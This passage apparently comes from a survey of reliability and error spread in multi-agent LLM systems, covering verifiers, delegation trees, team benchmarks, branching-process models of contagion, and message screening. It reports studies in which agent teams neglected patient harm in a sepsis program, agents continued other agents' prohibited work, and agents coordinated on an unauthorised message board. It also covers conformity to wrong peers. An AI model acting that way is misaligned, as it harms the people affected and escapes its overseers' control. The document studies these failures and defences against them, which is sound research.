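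Alternatives can also make a tree of necessary parts more reliable. If each of the 156 agents with a 1% error rate gets an independent second attempt, and a perfect selector chooses between the two, the error rate at each node drops to 0.01% and the tree succeeds 98% of the time instead of 21%. But the selector at each node is also a necessary part, and if it makes the wrong choice one time in a thousand, the tree's success rate falls to 84%.

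### What makes a verifier useful

A verifier is a test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects an agent's output. Few verifiers are perfect, and a verifier can only judge by what it is able to observe. Suppose that an agent is right with probability p, and that the verifier accepts a share A of right answers and a share B of wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is

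Ap / (Ap + B(1 − p))

This is higher than p only if A is greater than B. A verifier therefore helps if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, whatever its overall acceptance rate. Aksu states the same result in terms of odds, with acceptance multiplying the odds that an answer is right by A/B. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds to 7 to 1, so 87.5% of accepted answers are right. If it accepted 90% of both, the share would stay at 70%. If it accepted 60% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, which can happen when a model is more likely to accept confident prose, the share would fall to 64%.

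Each additional verifier multiplies the odds again, provided that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. Six verifiers of the first kind would raise the agent's accuracy from 70% to 99.9%. However, only 53% of right answers would pass all six, so the agent would need more attempts.

Retries with the same verifier don't have this effect. When the verifier rejects an answer and the agent tries again, the next accepted answer is still right 87.5% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that wrong answers that pass the verifier limit what retries can achieve, whatever the computing budget. On two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, no number of retries would let a weak model match the first attempt of a sufficiently strong one.

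Too many retries can do harm. If an agent can't solve a problem at all, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is 10% after one attempt and 65% after ten. When a wrong answer is worse than no answer, stopping early is better, and Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### Errors that a parent repairs

The formulas so far treat every error at a necessary node as fatal. If a parent notices and repairs a share c of its children's errors, the effective node error rate drops from e to e(1 − c). Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of the runs with a mistake still solved the task. If that share applied to a tree of 156 agents with a 1% error rate, the probability of success would rise from 21% to 34%. To raise it to 86%, parents would have to repair 90% of the errors.

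Repair depends heavily on whether anything signals the error. In Rahman and colleagues' data, programming agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because failed commands and tests exposed the mistakes. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the software reported, such as an attempt to build on an invalid site. They did much worse at remembering details when no error message prompted them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports the same weakness in long tasks across several desktop applications, where most failures began with a bad decision that produced no warning. Training a model on more successful runs raised its success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery worked much better.

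Errors are usually harder to catch when a parent reads a child's summary, since a wrong summary looks like a right one. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model review 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample excluded runs that a repair had saved, so agents may still repair some errors. The results suggest that a retry is often the wrong response, because in 56 runs the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Restoring the agents to their state before the error would have been enough in 35 runs.

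### Errors that don't matter

Only necessary nodes count towards n. If 96 of the 156 agents look up background information that the final answer doesn't depend on, 60 necessary nodes remain, and the probability of success at a 1% error rate is 55% instead of 21%. Using the total number of agents as n therefore underestimates the chance of success when much of the work is unnecessary.

What counts as necessary also depends on the user. Suppose 125 sub-agents each fill in one row of a table, with a 1% error rate. The chance of a flawless table is 28%, but on average only 1.25 rows are wrong. That is probably fine for a list of restaurants, but it isn't fine for a list of drug doses, or for 125 edits to a program that won't run unless they all fit together.

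### Tasks too hard for one agent

When splits and merges can fail, dividing a task into parts that must all succeed raises the success rate only if the parts are sufficiently easier than the whole. At the rates given at the start of this section, 95% for a good split and 98% for a good merge, using four necessary children is more reliable than answering directly if 0.95 × 0.98 × r⁴ is greater than a, where r is each child's success rate and a is the success rate of a direct answer.

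| Success of one agent alone | Success each child needs for delegation to pay |
|---|---|
| 20% | over 68% |
| 60% | over 90% |
| 90% | over 99% |
| 95% | impossible |

Delegation lowers reliability on a task that one agent nearly always solves, even if the children are perfect, but it can raise reliability on a task that one agent rarely solves, even if the children are fairly unreliable. This matches the results from Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game, where delegation helped little on easy items and a great deal on hard ones. If all of the 28 or more agents in a typical hard run were necessary, the 88% success rate on hard items would mean that at most about one agent in 200 made an error that no other agent repaired. The individual jobs must then have been much easier than the whole task, which is plausible in a game where every item has a fixed recipe.

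Nicolini advises answering directly when that is reliable enough, trying alternatives when there is a way to check them, and splitting a task into necessary parts only when each part can be verified and the results can be merged reliably. An agent can also gather information before choosing, as WebSwarm does before it divides up a search.

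## Measured errors in teams of agents

The error rates in the previous section were assumptions. Researchers can measure these rates by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team. Such experiments can also show whether an agent works as carefully in a team as it does alone.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison in 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five structures:

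- A *single agent* does the whole task.
- Three *independent* agents work without contact, and the software joins their answers without comparing them.
- A *coordinator* divides the work among three sub-agents and cross-checks their results over up to five rounds.
- In a *debate*, three agents challenge each other's answers for three rounds and then settle on one.
- A *hybrid* team has a coordinator, but its sub-agents can also exchange some messages.

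The nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranged from GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues fixed the structures in advance, so no agent decided whether to delegate. A team with a coordinator is a tree with fan-out 3 and depth 1.

### Where teams won and lost

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
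| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Debate did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%. The results for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are the least certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

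The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while a second goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. The crafting tasks are harder to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the diorite and crafted the item. The team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

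Delegation helped a great deal in Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game, but they had trained the model to delegate, and a single agent needed about 250 steps to make the hard items. The PlanCraft example needed three steps, so there was almost no work to divide among agents.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule held for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but debate helped on office tasks where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical support is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest, because the regression term for the rule loses significance (p = 0.105) once they allow for results from the same benchmark being related.

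### What "17.2 times" means

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures are for trace-level error amplification, which estimates from the tokens in the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't measure how often teams fail. For that, Kim and colleagues define task-level error amplification, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

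| Structure | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 47% | 7 |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46% | 28 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45% | 44 |
| Debate | 7.8 | 48% | 26 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37% | 11 |

The success rates here are averages over the four benchmarks other than SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. A single agent fails 53% of the time, so no team could fail 17 times as often. A factor of 17 would be too large even for very reliable agents, because the sum bound from the previous section limits a team of three to three times the failure rate of one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies this bound to independent agents.

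Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table give 1.2 for independent agents and roughly 1.0 for the other teams. Multiplying a node error rate by 17.2 would therefore greatly overestimate how often a team fails.

### Does the coordinator catch errors?

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between structures to a checking step. The coordinator checks sub-agents' results before they reach the final answer, while independent agents' mistakes reach it unchecked. Alternatively, coordinators may look good because some tasks happen to suit them.

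All the structures attempted the same tasks, so we can compare them within each benchmark. Teams with a coordinator beat independent agents on five of the six benchmarks, by between 6 and 11 percentage points, so the choice of tasks can't explain the whole difference. It does explain most of the coordinated team's largest gain, which was on the financial questions. The coordinated team scored 28 points higher than a single agent on those questions, but independent agents scored 20 points higher without any checking.

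The error counts also suggest that checking helps. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, depending on the configuration. The rate was 24% for independent agents and 8% under a coordinator. The three structures with some form of checking made 23% fewer factual errors than a single agent. This reduction is much smaller than the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 suggests. If those two figures were failure rates, the coordinator would have caught 74% of errors.

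It's less clear that the coordinator itself is responsible. Teams that debated had no coordinator and succeeded slightly more often, so it may be enough for some agent to compare the results. Teams with a coordinator also took more than twice as many turns as independent agents, and some of their advantage may come from the extra work. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of tokens, but their figures for success per thousand tokens imply that a team with a coordinator used about three times as many as a single agent.

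Their regression found no significant direct effect of trace-level amplification on success (p = 0.66) after accounting for other features of the teams. The test is weak because each structure has the same amplification value on every benchmark, leaving only five values to compare. A better test would use a coordinator that sees every result but can't reject or correct any. In the experiments in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread quickly through a central agent, so a coordinator can also do harm.

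### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also fail because no agent checks the team's work as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five Claude models. It built on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams did better on business goals and worse on ethical ones than individual agents.

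In the first task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so to catch 95% of cases even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to miss. The second task was a news recommender with a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

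One agent did each task alone. The team had nine agents, a project manager and eight programmers. The manager split the program into modules and assigned one to each programmer. The programmers could not message each other.

On the sepsis task, the team with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

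To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed that the program was harming patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. The model also recorded when an agent said that another agent should fix the problem, or argued that nothing needed fixing. It had to support every positive entry with a quotation from the transcript. With Mythos Preview, the team tested less often than the single agent, noticed harm less often, and was less likely to attempt a fix when it did notice.

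Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. They then tried several changes to the team. The table shows each change's average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of the sepsis gain that disappears when a regression controls for testing, noticing and fixing.

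| Change to the team | Sepsis | Recommender | Share explained, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with one agent | +24.1 | +12.4 | 84% |
| Name a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 | 76% |
| Publish a safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 | 6% |
| Do both | +31.8 | +8.5 | 62% |
| Add a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 | 74% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The specification was a document the manager wrote before dividing the work. It didn't make agents test more, so it probably worked by making each more cautious. The group chat helped Mythos Preview by 54 points on the sepsis task but didn't help Opus 4.6, and the chat's average effect on that task was not statistically significant.

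Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either, so it apparently matters that safety is one agent's job.

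The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is strong on the sepsis task but weak on the recommender, where testing, noticing and fixing explain only 16% of the gap. Even on the sepsis task, the regression can't prove that these behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. Since the goals conflicted, a lower safety score could also be a deliberate choice to save money, although a team that never ran the complete program could not have known what trade-off it had made.

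In a third set of tasks, a flat team of 11 agents and a layered team of 12, in which a partner delegated through four managers, wrote consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points below a single agent on a seven-point scale, and the layered team scored 0.95 below. But the layered team scored higher than the flat team when the analysis kept only the scenarios with complete data, so the experiment doesn't show that extra depth lowers ethics scores.

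### A node error rate that depends on the team

If agents checked independently, a larger team should notice more problems. With nine agents that each had a 10% chance of noticing a problem, at least one would notice it 61% of the time. In the sepsis experiment, at least one agent in the ordinary team noticed harm in only 27% of runs, averaged over the five models. Under independence, that corresponds to a 3.4% chance per agent.

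The chain formula uses a fixed node error rate, but that rate depends on how many errors the agents repair. If agents check less in larger teams, the rate rises with team size, and a rate measured on a single agent will be too low for a team.

To see how much this could matter, suppose each agent gets its part wrong 5% of the time before any checking, and a lone agent repairs 80% of its errors, which leaves a node error rate of 1%. Suppose also that the task succeeds only if every part is right. The first column of results keeps the repaired share at 80% however many agents there are. In the second column, that share falls in inverse proportion to the number of agents, to 27% with three agents and 9% with nine.

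| Agents | Success if checking stays constant | Success if checking declines | Success without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% | 86% |
| 9 | 91% | 66% | 63% |
| 27 | 76% | 26% | 25% |

With nine agents, the usual formula predicts a failure rate of 9%, while the true rate would be 34%. A safety lead who repaired 80% of errors in a team of any size would bring the failure rate back to that in the first column. The inverse proportion is only an assumption, because Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with nine on the programming tasks and tested no sizes in between, so their data don't show the shape of the decline.

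In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that between zero and five other models had endorsed an answer that was always wrong. On questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% with no peers to 43% with two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. The experiment measures conformity rather than neglected checks, and the peers existed only in the prompt. But it shows that merely mentioning other agents can change a model's error rate, and that the effect varies greatly between models.

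### Why similar agents add little

When several agents attempt the same task, the gain depends on how differently they reason. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 16 agents that voted or debated on seven sets of questions. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents. Sixteen identical agents reached 65.3% accuracy by voting, while two agents with different models and different instructions reached 67.7%. The best mixed groups reached 76.9%. The figure for identical agents is an average over three models, so part of the mixed groups' advantage may come from including a stronger model.

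Yang and colleagues explain the plateau with what they call effective channels, the number of agents that contribute something the others don't. Under their assumptions, each further channel removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty about the answer. They estimate the number by turning each agent's reasoning into a vector and measuring how far the vectors point in different directions. For two agents whose vectors have a cosine similarity of r (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated), the estimate is

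K* = 2^H, where H = −λ₁ log₂ λ₁ − λ₂ log₂ λ₂, λ₁ = (1 + r)/2 and λ₂ = (1 − r)/2

For two agents, the number of effective channels, K*, is 1 if their reasoning is identical and 2 if it is unrelated. At r = 0.9, K* is only about 1.2. On a set of science questions, groups of identical agents averaged 1.20 effective channels and 81.3% accuracy when they voted, while fully mixed groups averaged 1.52 and 87.5%. K* also rises when agents are wrong in different ways, so a high K* doesn't guarantee better answers.

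Something similar happens when agents generate ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the effective number of distinct proposals rose only from 3.1 in groups of three agents to 3.3 in groups of seven, so the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

Diversity is much less useful when every agent does a necessary part of the task. Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. A strong agent can outargue a weak one in a debate, but a coordinator that gives a weak agent a necessary part of the task has to rely on that agent's result.

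Larger teams also spend more of their effort coordinating. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their data in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a large team more than triples the turns. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined.

### Results on newer models

None of these studies covers the strongest models of December 2026, and results from older models already transfer poorly to newer ones. Kim and colleagues repeated the web research with three slightly newer models. With GPT-5.2, independent agents did 22% worse than a single agent, but they did 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 6% better with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The regression predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for all three models, but it was best for none of them. Yang and colleagues used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters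 and no long tasks, so their plateau at four agents is probably not a reliable guide for current coding agents. The reason for the plateau, that similar agents make similar mistakes, is more likely to still apply.

Newer models also benefit from a good division of work. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better at data analysis when a coordinating system directed the work. The paper tested whether a larger budget explained the improvement by forcing a single agent to make as many model calls as the coordinated one. The single agent gained little, because it typically performed one action and then repeated its answer until the budget ran out. Delegation does require a capable model. *The Harness Effect* (2026) evaluated six models on business tasks and found sub-agents reliable enough to use only with the two strongest.

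Better models don't necessarily check each other more. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reach near-total agreement and correct very few errors, while small models stay more independent. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task, which is consistent with that report, but the smallest on the recommender task, which is contrary to it. An operator therefore has to test a team of a new model's copies on the task at hand, even after testing the model alone or the team on another task.

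## Errors that spread from agent to agent

If one agent states a wrong fact, other agents may build on it and pass it on. We can model this as a branching process by counting carriers, which are the agents that pass on a given error. The error reproduction number is the average number of further carriers that each carrier creates. The number of carriers can grow even after the tree has stopped adding agents.

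Suppose each agent that passes on an error sends it to four others, each of these adopts it with probability 0.4, and half of the adopters correct it before passing it on. The error reproduction number is 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is below one, so the error dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents have passed it on, including the agent that made it. Without correction, the reproduction number is 1.6, and the probability that the error dies out is the smallest solution of q = (0.6 + 0.4q)⁴, which is about 0.23. In a large enough population, the error therefore keeps spreading about 77% of the time.

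The next table shows how an error by the root spreads through a tree with fan-out 4, where each agent passes the error only to its own sub-agents.

| Depth | Agents | Mean carriers with correction | Mean carriers without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.51 | 4.1 |

Even without correction, only 6% of the agents at depth 3 carry the error, because the total number of agents grows faster than the number with the error. But if every agent's part is necessary, even this small share can make the whole task fail.

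Errors spread much less easily up a tree than down it. A mistake in a parent's instructions reaches all of its sub-agents, while a mistake in a sub-agent's result reaches only its parent. The reproduction number on the way up therefore can't exceed one. At the rates above, it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so an error at depth 3 reaches the user 0.8% of the time. The danger is that a parent adopts a sub-agent's error and includes it in instructions to its other sub-agents.

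### One false notice in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues measured how far a single false claim travels through teams of three or four agents. They used six frameworks, which are software kits for building such teams. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents worked in a chain. In LangGraph and CrewAI, they formed a star, with a central agent directing the others. In AutoGen and CAMEL, they formed a mesh, where every agent read the whole conversation.

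The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on the claim without rejecting it. Every agent eventually adopted it in five frameworks, and 89% did on average in LangChain. Several teams included a reviewer, but the reviewers did not reliably stop the spread.

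In the two star networks, the claim spread to the whole team every time it started at the central agent. When it started at one of the workers, the adoption rate was 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. This difference is what one would expect if errors travel down more easily than up.

This setup is close to a worst case, because models are trained to follow their standing instructions and the agents may have had no way to check whether the data source had moved. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as ordinary messages in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge tasks, and checked whether the claims affected the final output. Plainly stated claims rarely did, except in MetaGPT's mathematics tasks, where they affected 47% of outputs. Claims that appeared to carry authority affected 77% to 100% of final outputs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. A team therefore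 has no single error reproduction number, because an error's spread depends so much on its wording.

The researchers also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at step 2, the claim had affected one round of work on average, compared with 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6. But the claim would have affected more work by a later step even if it were just as easy to correct.

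### A threshold for networks

Xie and colleagues model the probability sᵢ that agent i holds the claim. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. An agent that doesn't hold it has a probability β of adopting it from each carrier whose output it reads. In the next round the probability is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

where the product ∏ runs over all agents j whose output agent i reads. It gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. While carriers are rare, the term in square brackets is roughly β times the sum of the sⱼ, and the claim spreads if

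βρ > δ

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how quickly the number of possible message routes grows with their length. In a mesh of four agents, each agent can write to three others, so ρ = 3. In a star with three workers, the centre can write to all three but each worker can write only to the centre, so the number of routes triples every two steps and ρ = √3 ≈ 1.7.

An agent holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average, so βρ/δ serves as the error reproduction number. For two of the teams, the fitted values were β = 0.42 and δ = 0.08 (LangGraph's star) and β = 0.26 and δ = 0.10 (AutoGen's mesh). The resulting values of βρ/δ are about 9 and 8, far above the threshold.

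### Screening the messages

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a program that screens every message between agents. It splits the message into claims and compares each with a record of confirmed ones. It passes claims that follow from the record and sends contradictory ones back to the agent that wrote them, with the evidence and a request to rewrite. For claims that the record doesn't settle, the program has three modes. The speed mode forwards them with a warning, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all. The checks use a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini.

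The table averages the results over three frameworks, with plain and authoritative claims. AGrail is an existing guardrail that replaces a whole message if it classifies the message as unsafe.

| Method | Final output free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per good run | Seconds per good run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Screening, speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
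| Screening, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Screening, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |

AGrail stopped most of the false claims but usually also ruined the work. The speed mode seems to be the best trade-off, since the strict mode used 2.7 times as many tokens for five more good runs per hundred. The token counts exclude failed runs. If a failed run uses as many tokens as a good one, self-review needs about 40,000 tokens per good result, compared with 24,000 for the speed mode.

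Detecting the claim did almost nothing unless the program also blocked messages and sent them back. When the researchers removed that step, only 3% of final outputs were free of the claim, although the program still used about 35,000 tokens per run. The screening would probably do worse on claims its knowledge base doesn't cover.

In LangGraph, the strict mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ was zero, so βρ was still above δ. Under the model, the claim would eventually spread if the run went on, growing by about 7% a round and doubling every ten rounds. The estimate of δ is shaky because so few agents adopted the claim, but a screen may still fail in a very long run even if it works in a short one.

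### How often agents adopt or correct errors

A wrong message can mislead an agent that would have been right without it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested this by keeping the receiving agent's evidence fixed and changing only the message from the previous agent. Wrong messages overrode up to 32% of correct answers. In 94% of audited cases, the agent switched to the specific wrong answer in the message. At a 32% adoption rate and without correction, an error has a reproduction number of 0.96 if each agent passes it to three others, and 1.28 if each passes it to four.

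Errors can also shrink as they pass along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models answer factual questions. Each model saw the question and all earlier answers. They scored each answer for unsupported content on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in chains of two and from 0.42 to 0.27 in chains of three.

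Part of that drop comes from the choice of models. The average scores by position exactly match those by model, so the main chains evidently always began with GPT-5.3, which scored worst, and the longer ones ended with Llama-3-70B, which scored best. In a separate test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 at the end of a chain, compared with 0.42 at the start, so seeing earlier answers did seem to help, cutting the score by about a fifth. But factual accuracy in the three-model chains fell from 78.9% to 76.9% as later models deleted or "corrected" some true claims.

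Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual unsupported claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, deleted 11%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Roughly 30% to 50% of the claims survived each handoff, depending on whether weakened claims count as surviving. In a chain, where each message has one new reader, the claims die out. If four agents read each message and passed errors on at the same rate, the reproduction number would be between 1.2 and 2.

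These models could check the claims against their own knowledge, unlike agents that receive a false notice about a data source. Errors also become harder to detect as they change form. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 errors at the start of a chain of four agents that analysed company finances. GPT-4o detected 72% of them after the first agent but 51% after the fourth, because the agents had by then used the wrong figures in calculations and written conclusions. Checks at the handoffs between agents left 16% of the errors in place, while the same checks at the end of the chain left 58%. The error reproduction number can therefore rise along the chain even if all agents are equally careful.

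### Why rare errors can still become common

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply the same reasoning to unsafe behaviour. They propose that it can spread like an epidemic, through three processes that need to be measured separately. They were motivated partly by an incident, which they don't claim to explain, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 participants.

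| Process | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: an agent starts to misbehave without outside influence | 20 ordinary tasks per model | Prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of tasks |
| Contagion: an agent continues another agent's unsafe work | The same 20 scenarios, with unsafe work already in progress | Prohibited actions in 40% to 95% of tasks |
| Self-correction: a misbehaving agent stops | Not measured | None |

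The four models in the table were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to continue unsafe work than to obey a direct request for the same action. A model that refuses harmful requests may therefore still continue a harmful plan that another agent has started.

In the simplest version of the model, the reproduction number is dq. Here d is the number of agents to which a misbehaving agent hands its work before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour. The behaviour spreads once d exceeds 2.5 if q is 40%, or 1.05 if q is 95%.

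These thresholds are rough, because the experiment covered a single handoff of artificial material and did not test whether recipients would pass the behaviour on. When the records of the unsafe work were incomplete, two of the models took prohibited actions in only 0% to 20% of tasks. The share of tasks without harm can't be used as a correction rate, because some of those tasks timed out. Twenty tasks are also too few to show that misbehaviour is rare at the start, since a model with no violations in 20 tasks could still have a true violation rate of almost 14%.

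A low rate of new errors (the origin rate) does not ensure a low final rate, which also depends on the reproduction number, or how far each error spreads. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of making a certain kind of error, so one new error is expected per run. At a reproduction number of 0.8, an average of five agents per run carry the error, and cutting the origin rate to a tenth also cuts the number of carriers to a tenth.

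At 1.6, the chance that at least one error takes off is 54%. Cutting the origin rate tenfold lowers this chance to 7%, but any outbreak that does occur is as large as before. Over ten runs at the lower rate, the chance of at least one outbreak is again 54%. To make outbreaks smaller, an operator has to reduce the number of agents that read each message, make agents less likely to adopt errors, or speed up correction.

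Correcting errors can also make a single run much more likely to succeed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending the run in failure. Without correction, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about 60% survive. Reaching 60% without correction would require reducing the chance of a new error at each step from 3% to about 0.6%.

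### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues tested their equations by tracking a meaningless code word through teams of five agents. The predicted share of agents carrying the word was typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed share. They fitted two parameters to four data points per network, so this match supports the equations less than it seems to. On records of actual false claims, the predictions were typically off by about 17 points.

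The threshold βρ > δ failed to predict the spread in the chain. Messages in a one-way chain never return, so ρ is zero and the criterion can't be met, yet the code word reached 92% of the agents. The criterion describes growth over many rounds, and a chain of five agents has only four handoffs. For a team this small, multiplying the adoption rates along each route works better than checking whether the reproduction number is above one.

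The Galton-Watson model also did badly when Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *EVOMAL*. They found that a reproduction number calculated from single-step measurements overstated the observed growth roughly tenfold and ranked two of six models wrongly, because copies competed for the limited number of items that an agent retrieves.

A branching process also assumes that every carrier meets new agents, but members of a team keep hearing from each other. If three carriers write to the same agent, and each has a 40% chance of convincing it, the branching formula gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new carriers. But there is only one agent to convince, and it adopts the error with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. Repeated contact also explains how AutoGen's team of four can have a ratio of 8 when each agent has only three colleagues, since the ratio includes agents that drop the claim and adopt it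 again.

Agents may also respond to how many others agree. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents that ran Mistral 7B, a small model, and decided whether to share political posts. An agent almost never shared a post if 2 of its 10 contacts had done so. If 20 of its 100 contacts had, the probability of sharing it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

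Such agents can resist one carrier but give in to several. In random networks with five contacts per agent on average, a post reached half of the agents only if enough of them shared it from the start, and this minimum ranged from 6% to 21%. A branching process has no such minimum, because each starting case has its own independent chance of spreading widely. If agents treat errors like posts, a team in which no error spread from a single agent during testing could still fail when several agents make the same mistake at once, as copies of one model are likely to do.

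Better measurements can make these predictions more accurate. When Baumann and Starnini measured how one agent responded to each combination of number of contacts and share of adopters, they could predict the outcome in the whole network quite accurately. When they ignored the number of contacts, the predicted share of adopters was off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average in the networks with the most unequal numbers of contacts. But their agents had no memory of earlier decisions, which made prediction easier than it would be for most working agents.

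Shared memory fits the branching process model even less well. In a branching process, an error disappears when its last carrier stops passing it on. An error in a shared file remains after the agent that wrote it has finished or corrected itself. If 50 agents read the file each day and 10% of them adopt the error, there are five new adopters a day, even if each one corrects its own work and passes the error to no other agent. The reproduction number between agents is then zero, but the error never dies out. The readers' mistakes are also no longer independent, because they all come from the same entry. A single correction to the file protects every later reader, unlike a correction to an individual agent.

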